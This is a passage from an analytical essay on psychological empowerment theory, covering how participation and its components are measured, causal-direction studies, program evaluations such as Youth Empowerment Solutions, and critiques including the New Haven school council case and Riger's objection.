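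Other researchers also count time and responsibility. McMillan, Florin and colleagues (1995), in *Empowerment Praxis in Community Coalitions*, studied members of 35 local task forces against alcohol and drug problems in Rhode Island. Their idea of participation included the hours people gave, the roles they played, and the benefits and costs they experienced. Hours and roles distinguish the treasurer from someone who is only on the mailing list. Benefits and costs are reasons to keep coming or results of having come, and two people who do the same work may feel very differently about it. Rodrigues, Menezes and Ferreira (2024), in *The longitudinal effect of the quality of participation experiences*, focus on the quality of that experience, following young people in a Portuguese voluntary organization.

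Most of these measures rely on what people remember and are willing to report. Researchers have long found that some people who say in surveys that they voted don't appear in the official records, and people probably exaggerate their attendance at meetings too. Confident people may also remember their own part more generously than shy people do, which would make reported participation correlate with perceived control even if neither affected the other.

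Attendance sheets and minutes avoid this problem but have others. An attendance sheet shows who came but not who spoke, and it misses the phone calls and kitchen conversations where people do much of the organizing. Observers who take notes at every meeting can record more, but few studies can afford them.

### Component, cause or result

Zimmerman counts participation as part of psychological empowerment. *Uncovering the relationship between community participation* (Martinez-Damia, 2023), a survey of migrants in northern Italy, also includes it as one of three dimensions, alongside sociopolitical control and critical thinking. McMillan and colleagues treat participation as a separate variable that influences empowerment. They acknowledge that their concept is narrower than Zimmerman's and considered calling it "individual empowerment."

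Christens leaves open whether participation is a component of psychological empowerment or a distinct but related concept. He suspects that a general count of participation is too crude either way, because both the process of becoming empowered and its results may show up in more specific actions. For example, a newcomer who attends zoning meetings to learn how they work is going through an empowering process. When she organizes her street against a planning application two years later, that is closer to an empowered outcome. A scale that adds the two together can't show that one led to the other.

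Whether participation counts as part of empowerment is partly a choice of definition, and each choice has a drawback. If participation is included, the claim that participation increases empowerment is partly true by definition. A program could then report success as soon as residents attended its first meeting, whether or not they felt or understood anything new.

If participation is separate from empowerment, a person could be fully empowered without ever having done anything, which is odd for a theory that began as an objection to treating people as passive. But a tenant whose landlord repairs everything within a day has no reason to organize, and a woman who chaired her block association for ten years may not want to do it anymore. It seems wrong to call either of them less empowered for not taking part this year. Researchers could allow for this by asking what people did the last time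 they had a problem, but the usual scales count activities over a fixed period, whether or not anything was wrong.

Studies can avoid much of the difficulty by relating one component to another. Whether people who take part become more confident is a factual question, and its answer doesn't depend on whether "empowerment" covers both. But the components have to be measured separately, and McMillan and colleagues' measures overlap. They found that members' empowerment was most strongly related to their participation, their sense of community and a positive view of the task force's climate. But their concept of empowerment included how much members thought taking part had improved their knowledge and skills, and how much they expected to contribute in the future. Someone who rarely comes is unlikely to say the group taught them much, so some of the relationship is built into the measure.

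### Which comes first

The 1988 and 1992 surveys found that people who participated more also felt more in control, but each survey collected data at only one point in time. Peterson and colleagues' telephone survey has the same limit, although the arrows in its statistical model look causal. In the model, seeing drug dealing in the neighborhood leads people to take part, and taking part raises their sense that they can lead and influence policy. Seeing drug dealing also lowers confidence in the police, and people with less confidence take part less, so the two effects on participation partly cancel out.

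The model fit the data well and accounted for 27 percent of the differences in perceived control. But Peterson and colleagues had assumed the direction of causation beforehand. The answers could look much the same if people who already felt able to lead came to more meetings.

To separate cause from result, Christens, Peterson and Speer carried out a panel study, published in 2011, which means that they used repeated measurements of the same people. They analyzed it with a cross-lagged design. Leaving out whatever the model can't explain, such a design fits two equations:

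- later confidence = *a* × earlier confidence + *b* × earlier participation
- later participation = *c* × earlier participation + *d* × earlier confidence

"Confidence" here is short for the intrapersonal component. If *b* is clearly above zero, then among people who were equally confident at the start, those who took part more were more confident later. If *d* is clearly above zero, then among people who were equally active at the start, the more confident ones were more active later. Comparing the two paths gives some idea of which comes first. Christens, Peterson and Speer also treated confidence and participation as latent constructs, estimating each from what several measurements had in common, so that one badly worded question would distort the results less.

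Their result supported the path from participation to the intrapersonal component. Peterson and colleagues cite it as confirming that direction, and Christens writes that this kind of empowerment tends to develop as people take part in empowering settings. Both describe the direction of the effect but not its size, so they don't show how much a year of meetings would change a doubtful resident.

Other longitudinal studies found something different. Zimmerman discusses an analysis of neighborhood associations by Chavis and Wandersman, which suggested that participation and a sense of personal power each increase the other. *Directionality of the associations* (Boudrias, 2014) reports a survey of 818 healthcare workers, repeated three times at yearly intervals, that used the workplace concept also called psychological empowerment. Employees who felt more empowered were more involved in their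 work later, but involvement didn't predict later empowerment, although the results for the separate dimensions of empowerment were less clear. The difference may come from the setting. Healthcare workers have to be at work however they feel, and those who find the work meaningful may put more into it, while a resident who has never been to a public meeting has more to learn about herself by going.

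Cross-lagged designs in general also have a problem. Suppose that Rosa has always been more active in her community and more confident than her neighbor Paul. A single survey measures each of them in a particular month, so Rosa's score is only a rough guide to how confident she usually is. Her participation is another clue to the kind of person she is, so it will help predict her later confidence even if no meeting ever changed how she felt.

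*Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* (Usami, Todo and Murayama, 2019) discusses the criticism that the standard model mixes lasting differences between people with changes within a person, and presents alternatives. Some newer models separate each person's usual level from the ups and downs around it, which generally takes at least three surveys. An example with real data in *A Unified Framework of Longitudinal Models to Examine Reciprocal Relations* shows a "great risk" of reaching different conclusions with different models.

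The timing of surveys is another difficulty. If chairing a meeting in March makes someone more confident in April, two surveys a year apart are poorly suited to detecting it. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, question current practice after examining models in which two variables can influence each other at the same time.

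The 2011 study is still better evidence than a single survey, and it makes it less likely that the relationship exists only because confident people join groups, though confidence may also affect who joins. The study doesn't show that participation improves understanding, and the survey of organizing initiatives by Christens and colleagues found no clear link between participation and understanding.

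### Testing a program

An experiment addresses cases like Rosa's more directly, because randomly assigning the opportunity to take part should put about equal numbers of people like her in each group.

Youth Empowerment Solutions is an after-school program that the University of Michigan developed and piloted in the area of Flint, Michigan. It aims to help middle school students gain confidence in themselves, think critically about their community, and work with adults to change it, which closely matches the three components. In *Youth Empowerment Solutions*, Zimmerman, Eisman and colleagues (2017) evaluated the program with 367 students from 13 urban and suburban schools, using a modified randomized control group design. They expected students in the program to become more empowered, develop better overall, and cause less trouble.

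*Study results show that YES program empowers youth to improve their community* (University of Michigan School of Public Health, 2017) reports that the five-year evaluation found the program had succeeded in its three aims, and that students also behaved more helpfully toward others and less antisocially. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so the gains could be large or barely noticeable. Zimmerman was also evaluating a program built on his own theory, which is common in this field but is a reason to want an independent replication.

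Random assignment prevents bias only when an evaluator compares the full groups as they were assigned. Students drop out of after-school programs, and those who stay longest are often the keenest. An evaluator who compares students who received much of the program with those who received little is again comparing students who may have differed from the start, like Rosa and Paul. Such a comparison can still be useful, especially if the evaluator adjusts for how students scored beforehand, but it's weaker evidence than the word "randomized" suggests.

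The program also teaches confidence, critical thinking and working with adults, so a good result supports the program as a whole. Such a result doesn't show whether working on a community project did more than, say, the attention of a friendly adult twice a week. A trial that gave one group the lessons and another the lessons plus a project could isolate the project's effect, but it would need many more schools.

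### Attending and deciding

Many participation scales give the same score to someone who changed a policy and someone who listened to others discuss it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the decision would have been different if the participants had wanted something else. For example, residents who attend a meeting to comment on the color of the benches in a park that the city has already sold are participating, but they have no influence on the sale.

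The definition of the behavioral component doesn't quite distinguish taking part from having influence, because it requires only that people intend to influence the outcome. A resident who protests against the sale of the park and loses still meets it. This is reasonable for a theory about people, who don't control what others do, but it means that someone can score high on participation and have no influence.

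Sometimes the influence is easy to see. Christens and Dolan (2011) describe a youth organizing initiative that brought about new programs, policy changes and new institutions while also developing its members as leaders. McMillan and colleagues measured influence separately, by how far each task force had affected the policies and spending of other local institutions a year later. The only predictors were how empowered the members were as a group and how positive they found the task force's climate. The amount of participation did not predict influence, though with only 35 task forces the study could easily have missed a real effect.

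*Leveraging Psychological Empowerment in Community-based Participatory Research* (Jurkowski, Perry and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to give participants real influence. Researchers worked with two Greater Boston agencies that run Head Start, the US government's preschool program for low-income families, to adapt a program against childhood obesity, which 16 centers then used. The researchers worried about tokenism, in which people with less power go along with the ideas of people with more. The risk was obvious because parents depended on the teachers for their children's well-being and on the agencies for services, and teachers reported to administrators who were also involved.

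Each agency had a community advisory board, and the members were:

| Board | Parents | Teachers and other Head Start staff | Administrators | People from the wider community | All members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 26 |

Much of the work was removing ordinary obstacles to taking part. The boards met at the Head Start centers during the school day, with a meal, interpreters and gift cards to pay members for their time, and the project paid for someone to cover the teachers' classes. The researchers trained members in research ethics and in what influences childhood obesity. Members worked in small groups and took turns presenting to the whole board, so that quieter people would also speak. The boards decided by majority vote after discussion. When they proposed changes to the program, the research team worked on them and brought the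 results back for review.

Bringing the work back to members mattered more than the meals, because it let them see what had become of their suggestions and object. Majority voting helped the parents less. Even with both community representatives on their side, they had 10 of 20 votes on the first board and 7 of 26 on the second. They needed staff votes to win anything, and a teacher may hesitate to vote against her supervisor.

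The boards also joined after some of the most important choices had been made. The lead researcher had approached the agencies' administrators with results from an earlier obesity project in upstate New York, and the researchers and administrators settled the subject, the theoretical framework and the budget in the grant proposal. The parents could help decide how a program against obesity should work, but not whether the money should go to something they thought more urgent, such as asthma or rent. This may be unavoidable when a funder requires a detailed proposal, and Jurkowski and colleagues did involve the agencies before writing it. Still, the parents influenced fewer decisions than the word "partnership" might suggest.

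The case is also an example of better records of participation. Two graduate assistants took notes at all 24 board meetings and 35 research team meetings in the first year. They sorted the notes into categories, agreeing in 72 to 94 percent of cases. Because the categories came partly from empowerment theory, the analysis was better suited to finding examples of empowering activities than to finding failures. Jurkowski and colleagues report on the process and leave the effects on participants to later publications. With notes this detailed, researchers could list what the parents asked for and check how much of it reached the program that families received.

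## How the three components fit together and are measured

A researcher who measures all three components gets three scores for each person. To say that one resident is more empowered than another, or that a course made people more empowered, she has to decide whether the three belong together and how to combine them, and researchers disagree about both.

### Symptoms and ingredients

A doctor who wants to know how drunk a man is can listen to his speech, watch him walk and test his reactions. Drunkenness affects all three, so they should get worse together. If he can't walk because of a broken leg, she can still learn most of what she needs from his speech and reactions. Statisticians call this a reflective model, because one hidden condition produces all the scores.

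She can also ask how much beer, wine and whisky he has had. These add up to the alcohol he has drunk, but they need not rise together, since a man who has had six beers may not have touched the wine. If she forgets to ask about whisky, his other answers won't help her guess how much he had. This is a formative model, in which the scores together make up what she wants to measure.

Applied to psychological empowerment, the two models are:

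- reflective: score on each component = loading × empowerment + error
- formative: empowerment = *a* × intrapersonal + *b* × interactional + *c* × behavioral

A loading measures how strongly empowerment affects a component, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights of the components. Formative models often add a term for anything else that contributes to empowerment.

The difference matters when only one score changes. Suppose a tenant learns how housing court works but feels no more confident and does nothing new. On the formative model, she is now more empowered because one of the components that make up empowerment has increased. On the reflective model, a gain in empowerment should also have raised her confidence and activity, so the researcher would suspect that the higher knowledge score reflects something else.

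In a 2014 article, N. Andrew Peterson examined how psychological empowerment relates to its components. Empowerment is a higher-order construct, meaning that its components are themselves constructs, each measured by questionnaire items. Peterson distinguished three possibilities: the components may be manifestations of empowerment (the reflective model), they may form it, or they may be separate concepts that share a name. He argued that researchers had adopted the reflective model without much thought, that it was the wrong one, and that studies could reach very different results depending on the choice.

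### Two Portuguese studies and a test that cannot fail

Miguel, Ornelas and Maroco (2015), in *Defining psychological empowerment construct*, tested both models. They translated three existing scales into Portuguese, one for each component, and gave them to people in a program that formally recognizes what they have already learned outside school. The reflective model fit the answers better. Their final model has empowerment at the top, the three components below it, and six narrower factors below those. Two of the six are policy control and leadership competence, as in the Sociopolitical Control Scale. Three concern power: where it comes from, what it is like and which instruments people use to exercise it. The sixth is how people take part.

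Two years later Rodrigues, Menezes and Ferreira (2017), in *Validating the formative nature of psychological empowerment construct*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied 861 participants in youth community organizing, also in Portugal, with a 46-item measure that included a fourth, relational component. They used confirmatory tetrad analysis, which relies on a neat consequence of the reflective model. If a single trait produces the scores, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings. With four measures whose loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlations include:

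- measures 1 and 2: 0.72, and measures 3 and 4: 0.42, with a product of 0.302
- measures 1 and 3: 0.63, and measures 2 and 4: 0.48, with a product of 0.302

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. A tetrad is the difference between two such products, so it should be zero under the reflective model. If the tetrads in the data are clearly different from zero, that is evidence against the model. Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that a formative model suits psychological empowerment better.

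Neither study settles whether the components make up empowerment or result from it. A tetrad can also differ from zero because two questions share a quirk of wording, so rejecting one reflective model doesn't show that the components are ingredients. Researchers who compare fit can estimate a formative model only by including something that empowerment is supposed to influence, and the estimated weights change with what they include. The two teams also gave different questionnaires to different people.

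In the United States, Eisman, Zimmerman and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological Empowerment Among Urban Youth*, analyzed answers from 367 middle school students, collected before the trial of Youth Empowerment Solutions began. Christens had pointed out a few years earlier that no study had yet validated the three-component structure. Eisman and colleagues used three measures for each component. A model with three related factors fit significantly better than a model with a single factor for all nine measures, which supports treating the components as distinct. But the factors correlated at between 0.83 and 0.92, so any two of them shared roughly 70 to 85 percent of their variance.

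Eisman and colleagues then added a single empowerment factor above the three components and found that all three loaded on it significantly. This adds less than it seems to because, as they acknowledge, the model with the extra factor is statistically equivalent to the one without it. Three components have three correlations among them, and the extra factor has three loadings that can be chosen to match them. If the correlations were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, for example, loadings of 0.49, 0.61 and 0.82 would reproduce them. Some patterns would make the model break down, such as exactly one negative correlation, but most patterns of positive correlations fit perfectly. With four components, there would be six correlations and only four loadings, so the model could fit the data poorly.

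The components could also be correlated because they affect each other, without a hidden trait that influences all three. The panel study by Christens, Peterson and Speer suggested that participation makes people more confident, and confident people may be more willing to learn how a setting works. Anderson tested for a feedback loop between the components in *A structural analysis of young women's interpersonal empowerment*. Such a loop could produce high correlations after a few years even if the three had started out unrelated. This may be the most useful possibility for a program to investigate, since knowing how the components affect each other would show where to intervene.

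### Where the components come apart

The correlations among the Flint-area students are much higher than research on adults would suggest, probably in part because of the questions. The leadership efficacy and leadership behavior scales both covered leading groups, organizing people and getting others to follow one's ideas. The first measured whether students felt able to do these things, and the second whether they did them. The interactional measures included the support students got from mentors, the number of adults who could help them with local problems, and agreement with statements such as "I know what things are needed to do a community project." A confident student will probably agree with that statement whether or not it's true.

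Studies of adults have usually measured understanding by how much people agree with statements about how power works. Measured that way, understanding and confidence often don't rise together. Speer examined the intrapersonal and interactional components side by side in an article published in 2000, and later took part in a study that also compared people with different incomes. People who felt that their organization connected them to the broader community scored higher on the interactional component at every income level, but on the intrapersonal component only if they had low or middle incomes. Members' connection to the organization itself was unrelated to the interactional component, and was related to the intrapersonal component only among people with higher incomes.

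Such results don't fit the reflective model well. If one trait produced both components, anything associated with that trait should be associated with both, and more strongly with the component that has the higher loading. The formative model can explain a variable that is associated with only one component, because it allows the components to have different sources.

Another way to see the components separate is to look at people instead of variables. For *Critical hopefulness* (2013), Christens, Collura and Tahir applied latent class analysis to the answers of 1,322 people. The method sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, without the researchers deciding in advance who belongs where. Four groups emerged:

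| | Relatively hopeful | Relatively alienated |
|---|---|---|
| **Relatively critical** | Critical and hopeful | Critical but alienated |
| **Relatively uncritical** | Uncritical but hopeful | Uncritical and alienated |

"Hopeful" refers to people's belief that they can take part and have influence, and "critical" to their awareness of how social power works. If both came from one strong trait, most people would be in the top left or bottom right of the table. A single score is least accurate for people in the other two groups. A woman who understands how the powerful get their way but believes nothing can be done might get the same middling total as a hopeful volunteer who has never wondered why the council ignores his street.

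Organizers want people to be in the critical and hopeful group, but research before 2018 had found relatively few who were. Christens, Byrd and colleagues (2018), in *Critical Hopefulness Among Urban High School Students*, surveyed 389 students in the northeastern United States and found seven groups instead of four. A larger share of the students than of the adults in 2013 were in groups that combined critical awareness with hope, and students who identified as Hispanic or Latinx were more likely to be in one such group. It's hard to say why, because the students differed from the adults in ethnicity and place as well as age, and 94 percent of the 2013 sample was non-Hispanic white.

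The number of groups shouldn't be taken too literally. Latent class analysis can divide people who differ only by degree, as one could divide a population into short, medium and tall. The labels "hopeful" and "critical" are also relative to others in the same sample, and, as with Speer and Peterson's scale, "uncritical" may include someone who knows her town well and thinks it is run fairly. But the mismatched groups agree with the studies of separate correlates, and together they make it unlikely that confidence and critical awareness reflect a single underlying factor.

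### Making one score out of three

Zimmerman suggested that researchers could add the components into a total. The components have different scales, so a researcher would first standardize them by subtracting the sample's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 0 is then average, and a score of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above it. Here are three imaginary residents with the same total:

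| Resident | Intrapersonal | Interactional | Behavioral | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Karl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ines | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

Dora is very sure of herself, but knows and does no more than the average resident. Karl is slightly above average in everything. Ines understands the town better than almost anyone, but doubts that she can change it. If we add up their scores on the three components, they come out equally empowered. If we use each person's lowest score instead, Karl ranks first, then Dora, then Ines.

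Anyone who uses the sum assumes that a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. A gain of one standard deviation in confidence counts the same as a gain of one standard deviation in understanding, even for someone who is already confident. An after-school course or AI assistant with the sum as its target can also raise the total by working on whichever component is easiest to raise.

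The lowest-score rule rests on the opposite assumption, that the weakest component limits the person and strength in the others can't make up for it. This fits Zimmerman's idea of understanding as a bridge between belief and action, since a partial bridge doesn't connect the two. But the rule is harsh, because Ines's score would stay at −1 even if she read every document the council ever published. It also makes no allowance for people who divide the work, such as a tenant who leaves the legal side to her association's organizer and is good at everything else.

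Measurement error also affects the two rules differently. Errors tend to cancel out in a sum, but the lowest of three scores is often the one with the most negative error. Suppose each score has a reliability of .75, so that the typical error is half a standard deviation. If Karl's true scores are all 0.5, his lowest measured score will average about 0.1, and Dora's will average about −0.3. Karl still comes out ahead, but by less than the table shows, and the order could easily be reversed in a single survey.

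Researchers who study psychological empowerment at work draw on both rules. *Empowerment at Work*, by Serrenho, Rebelo dos Santos and colleagues, reports that the concept's four dimensions combine additively, but also that the experience of empowerment is limited if one of them is absent. In its example, an employee who thinks the job could have an impact but lacks the competence to do it won't feel empowered. On a strictly additive rule, a greater sense of meaning could make up for the missing competence, so the example is closer to the lowest-score rule.

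Researchers could report the three component scores separately. Zimmerman also held that empowerment comes in different intensities and has no threshold above which a person counts as empowered, so the theory doesn't require a single overall judgment. But a funder choosing between two programs will still want to know which did better, and if one raised confidence and the other understanding, someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

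### Christens's fourth component

Christens proposed in 2011 that the theory needed a relational component. One reason was Stephanie Riger's 1993 criticism that empowerment theory valued mastery and independence, traditionally associated with men, over connection and community. Another was that much of the theory already treats power as something people exercise together. People even score higher on the scale of understanding if they agree that power comes from relationships. But a person can agree with that and still lack such relationships, so Christens wanted to assess the relationships themselves.

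He described five elements, and suggested survey items for three of them:

| Element | What it involves | Suggested item |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative competence | Forming relationships that hold a group together | "I am good at building meaningful relationships with other people" |
| Bridging social divisions | Building trust across lines such as class, race or religion | |
| Facilitating others' empowerment | Giving others chances to decide and lead, and guiding them | "I feel strongest when I am investing in the people around me" |
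| Mobilizing networks | Drawing on relationships to get people to act | |
| Passing on a legacy | Preparing successors, so that achievements last | "I have knowledge and skills that I am passing on to others" |

Some evidence supports the idea. Speer and colleagues compared two community organizing initiatives in 1995 and found higher psychological empowerment among participants in the one that emphasized relationships than in the one that put more weight on issues. Because they compared only two initiatives, many other differences could explain the result. Stephen Russell and colleagues interviewed student leaders of gay–straight alliances in American high schools, who described empowerment partly as belonging to a group and wanting to empower its other members. One said that people can't stay empowered for long without being connected to others.

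The proposal has some difficulties, several of which Christens mentions himself. Relationships could fit into the existing components, since making allies is a skill and contacting them is an action. Eisman and colleagues counted ties to adults as part of the interactional component, though they would like future studies to separate the two. The suggested items also ask what people think of themselves. For example, "I am good at building meaningful relationships" is a belief about one's competence, which would ordinarily belong to the intrapersonal component.

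Christens's other suggestion, social network analysis, avoids this problem. Researchers ask everyone in a group whom they talk to, work with or turn to for help, and map the answers. The map would show if a woman claims many allies but nobody names her. It can also reveal advantages that a count of friends would miss. The sociologist Ronald Burt has shown that people can gain power by linking groups that otherwise have little contact, because information and favors between the groups have to pass through them. Such a person has an interest in keeping the groups apart. Christens allows that empowered people may sometimes leave such gaps open, but this is in tension with the element of bridging divisions.

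Facilitating others' empowerment has limits too. Judith Gruber and Edison Trickett's 1987 study of an alternative high school's policy council, cited by Christens, found that one person can't always empower another, particularly when they are very unequal. A teacher who hands out authority, for example, can usually take it back. The finding resembles Rappaport's worry about professionals.

### Whether one scale could serve everyone

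Zimmerman objected to a universal measure of empowerment because empowerment varies too much with the person and the setting. By asking about speaking at public meetings, for example, a researcher could learn something about a member of a civic association but very little about someone in a mutual help group for former patients, who may be concentrating on staying out of the hospital. If the researcher drops everything specific to one setting, only vague items about feeling in control in general remain. Those come close to measuring a personality trait, which Zimmerman wanted to avoid. Eisman and colleagues heed this warning, saying that their own measure may not suit all middle school students.

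Using different scales makes findings hard to compare. Suppose a program in Flint raises scores on its own scale by 0.3 standard deviations and a program in Lisbon raises scores on a different scale by 0.5. The Lisbon program may have done more, its scale may have been easier to move, or its participants may have varied less to begin with, which makes any gain look larger in standard deviations. Further analysis of the two sets of scores can't show which explanation is right. The two Portuguese teams' different results could likewise come from the concept, the questionnaires or the people.

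Without common scales, the theory is also too easy to protect from failed predictions. If a predicted link between participation and understanding doesn't appear, a researcher can always reply that empowerment takes another form in that setting. She may be right, but unless she specified that form beforehand, her reply keeps the failed prediction from counting as evidence against the theory.

Using the same scale everywhere doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. The policy control item about having many ways to influence the government may mean something different to a recent immigrant than to a retired civil servant. Researchers can partly check this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to each other in the same way in both groups. Eisman and colleagues name invariance over time as a next step for their measure. Without it, a change in students' scores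 after a program could partly reflect a change in how they understand the questions.

Language testing offers a model for meeting both concerns. European schools use the same six levels for French and Polish, although the exams have no words in common, because each level describes what a learner can do, such as follow a conversation about familiar matters. Researchers on empowerment could likewise agree on shared descriptions, such as "can name the person who decides about the problem and what would influence that person", and let each study write the questions and correct answers for its own setting. This would work best for the interactional component, where answers can often be checked against facts. It would be harder for confidence, and researchers would still have to show that a given level in a tenants' association is about as demanding as the same level in a hospital ward.

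## Psychological empowerment without actual power

The three components cover what a person believes, understands and does. None of them requires the person to get what she wants, so someone could have all three and still have no power. Zimmerman accepted this and defended it in a 1995 article. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Power is authority.
2. Psychological empowerment is a feeling of control, a critical awareness of one's environment and active engagement in it.
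3. People without authority have changed policy.
4. Therefore, people don't need actual power to be psychologically empowered.

History supports the third premise. American civil rights organizers helped change federal law in the 1960s, when many of the people they organized couldn't register to vote.

But the meaning of "power" shifts between the first line and the last. People who get a law changed have influence over it, and most of us would call that power even if they held no office. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as getting others to do what they wouldn't otherwise do, and the civil rights organizers had a good deal of that. Their example shows that people can be empowered without authority, but not that they can be empowered without influence as well.

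In *On power and empowerment*, Pratto (2015) criticizes theories that treat power as control over other people's outcomes. She avoids the ambiguity by defining empowerment as the ability to achieve one's goals. By this definition, a resident's empowerment depends on whether she can, for example, get a road project stopped, not on her title or how capable she feels.

Zimmerman's conclusion follows from his second premise alone. If psychological empowerment consists of belief, awareness and engagement, the definition allows a person to have all three and influence nothing. The dispute is therefore about whether the definition is a good one. Zimmerman defends it mainly on the grounds that people don't always want control. In some settings they may want to be better informed, more skilled or more involved in decisions.

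### A school council in New Haven

Zimmerman applied his view to a case that seemed to count against it. Gruber and Trickett (1987), in *Can We Empower Others?*, studied High School in the Community, a public school that teachers founded in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1970. It had no principal, and at first the teachers decided everything together. They soon set up a policy council to share power with parents and students. They did this partly for practical reasons, because the school was under attack and needed parents' support, and because involving parents helped it meet federal funding guidelines.

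The council first met in January 1971. Its five parents, five students and five teachers had one vote each, so parents and students together could outvote the teachers on most important matters. The bylaws covered the general allocation of money, hiring and firing, discipline, attendance, curriculum and admissions. At first the council acted independently. It refused to admit ninth graders, against the wishes of most teachers, and one year it rejected every candidate for a teaching job.

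This didn't last. Teachers raised well over two-thirds of the issues. When the council discussed what to look for in a new English teacher, the parents mostly asked the staff for their opinions, and only one student spoke, after a teacher had prodded the students. In 1971 the faculty asked the council to approve an attendance policy that was already in effect, and in 1973 they reorganized the school's administration without informing it. Over a third of the meetings in the last two years of the four-year study failed to reach a quorum, and in the last year the council didn't meet until February.

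Gruber and Trickett had verbatim notes of every council meeting and yearly interviews with council members and teachers. They define empowerment as the decision-making power that people actually have in an organization, and by that standard the council failed. They trace the failure to advantages that teachers brought to the council. Teachers were in the building all day, knew the budget, had professional expertise and would have to carry out whatever the council decided. One teacher stopped a discussion of a new school calendar by saying it was "dangerous" for the council to take it up before the faculty had. Some parents admitted they were afraid of antagonizing their child's teachers.

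They conclude that one group empowering another is paradoxical. A group can hand out power only because the institution already favors it, and the institution usually stays the same afterward. The new body is therefore weak and accomplishes little, which gives the original group a reason not to hand over more.

The case is hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's first premise, because the parents and students did have authority. The bylaws gave them two-thirds of the votes on the school's governing body, but the teachers still governed. If power is authority, we would have to say that the parents and students held most of the power even though they didn't run the school.

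### Zimmerman's answer

Zimmerman replied that parents and students could have become psychologically empowered even though the staff kept the final say. He argued that they may have come to feel more in control, learned how the school worked, and taken an active part in its decisions, which would cover each component of psychological empowerment. We can check some of these possibilities against Gruber and Trickett's account.

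Zimmerman has a point about feelings. Gruber and Trickett report that the school increased both parents' and students' belief that they could influence things they didn't like about it. But this result is for the whole school, which also sent teachers to visit new students' families and let students design part of their own curriculum. The council's members were hopeful early on but became frustrated.

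The evidence on understanding is more mixed. Parents and students felt they knew too little to draw up their own budget, so they did little more than look over the faculty's. One father said it was hard for parents to come every two weeks and feel that they knew enough to decide. But another parent complained in a meeting that the teachers set the agenda, and that if the teachers didn't raise a problem, nobody else knew it existed. Her complaint is a good analysis of who controlled the council, and Zimmerman would count it as knowledge of causal agents, which she may have gained by taking part in the council and losing.

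Participation is the weakest part of the answer. Members had the opportunity to take part, but many spoke only when asked for their opinion, and many later stayed away.

The students did better when they knew something the teachers didn't. After the school lost several days to a teachers' strike in 1973, the faculty proposed a new schedule. Student members explained how their classmates would probably react, and the council substantially rewrote the proposal. For that one decision, the students had knowledge, took part and had influence.

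So Zimmerman's answer may be right about some members. But the case also suggests that a lack of influence weakens the components of psychological empowerment over time. People who saw that the council decided little became frustrated and stopped coming. Even if psychological empowerment doesn't require power by definition, people may need to win occasionally to sustain it. One school can't establish this, and Gruber and Trickett mention another possible cause, that the excitement of founding something new had worn off.

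### Whether control is enough

Zimmerman also remarked that actual control, though unnecessary, may be *sufficient* for psychological empowerment. This is hard to reconcile with his view that psychological empowerment requires all three components. If control were sufficient, everyone who had it would also have the beliefs, understanding and involvement.

Exceptions are easy to find. Suppose a man inherits most of the shares in his family's factory. He could replace the board, but he is terrified of meetings, has no idea what the company owes and lets his uncle vote for him. He has control but none of the components of psychological empowerment. The same is largely true of the parents in New Haven, if the ten-to-five majority they formed with the students counts as control.

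One could reply that "control" should mean control that a person exercises, which neither the heir nor the parents did. Control in this sense guarantees the behavioral component, because exercising control is a kind of action, but it doesn't guarantee the other two. For example, the tenant who leaves everything to her association's organizer may think her heating was repaired by luck.

A better defense is to read the remark as a prediction that people who get real control will eventually become more confident, learn how things work and do more. That seems plausible, but it depends on the setting. Kroeker (1995), in *Individual, Organizational, and Societal Empowerment*, spent seven months as a participant observer in a Nicaraguan agricultural cooperative, which is supposed to belong to its members. Some of its features enhanced empowerment at the personal, organizational and societal levels,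 and others impeded it. If control usually leads to psychological empowerment but sometimes doesn't, Zimmerman should have called it helpful, which would not have conflicted with the rest of his theory.

### Riger's objection

In *What's wrong with empowerment*, the best-known critique of the concept, the feminist psychologist Stephanie Riger (1993) argued that researchers often mistake a sense of empowerment for power. If a program makes tenants feel more effective while rents, laws and landlords stay the same, its evaluators may still report success. The feeling could even do harm, since people who think they have a say may stop demanding one.

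Riger cites a study by Elizabeth Ozer and Albert Bandura that is a useful test of this worry. Women who took a self-defense course became more confident that they could protect themselves, felt less vulnerable and went out more freely. These gains are real, but the course did nothing to reduce the number of men who attack women, and someone who heard only that it had "empowered" women might not realize that.

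The philosopher Joanne Ciulla uses the term "bogus empowerment" for employers deliberately giving staff the feeling of power without actual power. In *Leadership and the Problem of Bogus Empowerment*, she holds that empowering people changes their relationship to those who hold power over them. Her definition of empowerment includes the freedom and resources to act on one's own judgment, as well as confidence and competence. By this definition, an employee who leaves a motivational course feeling capable but still needs a signature to order office supplies hasn't been empowered.

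Zimmerman partly answers this criticism by distinguishing psychological empowerment from power, which implies that reporting one as the other is a mistake. He can add that the theory has organizational and community levels, where researchers can look for influence over policy. But this helps only if they do look, and Perkins thinks too few of them do. Rappaport, who founded the approach, used "empowerment" to convey both a psychological sense of control and a concern with actual social influence, political power and legal rights. A study that measures only the sense of control therefore leaves out half of what he meant.

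Riger also complained that the theory values individual mastery over community. She worried that people who become more empowered as individuals may end up competing with one another. Her complaint helped prompt Christens's relational component.

This criticism is fairer to the field than to Zimmerman. Three years before Riger's article, Zimmerman rejected the trait conception and linked a sense of community to perceived control and participation.

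Still, neither Zimmerman nor Christens quite answers Riger. In their versions, relationships matter largely because they help people gain influence, whereas Riger argued that community is worth having in itself. One New Haven parent wanted to feel comfortable with the school but said, "I don't feel like I need to control it." In Zimmerman's theory, this parent lacks motivation to control. If Riger is right, trusting the teachers might be a good way to belong to a school. It's hard to know which view fits better, because other parents said that parents aren't supposed to have a say, and people who have learned to expect nothing can look content.

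### Two recent revisions

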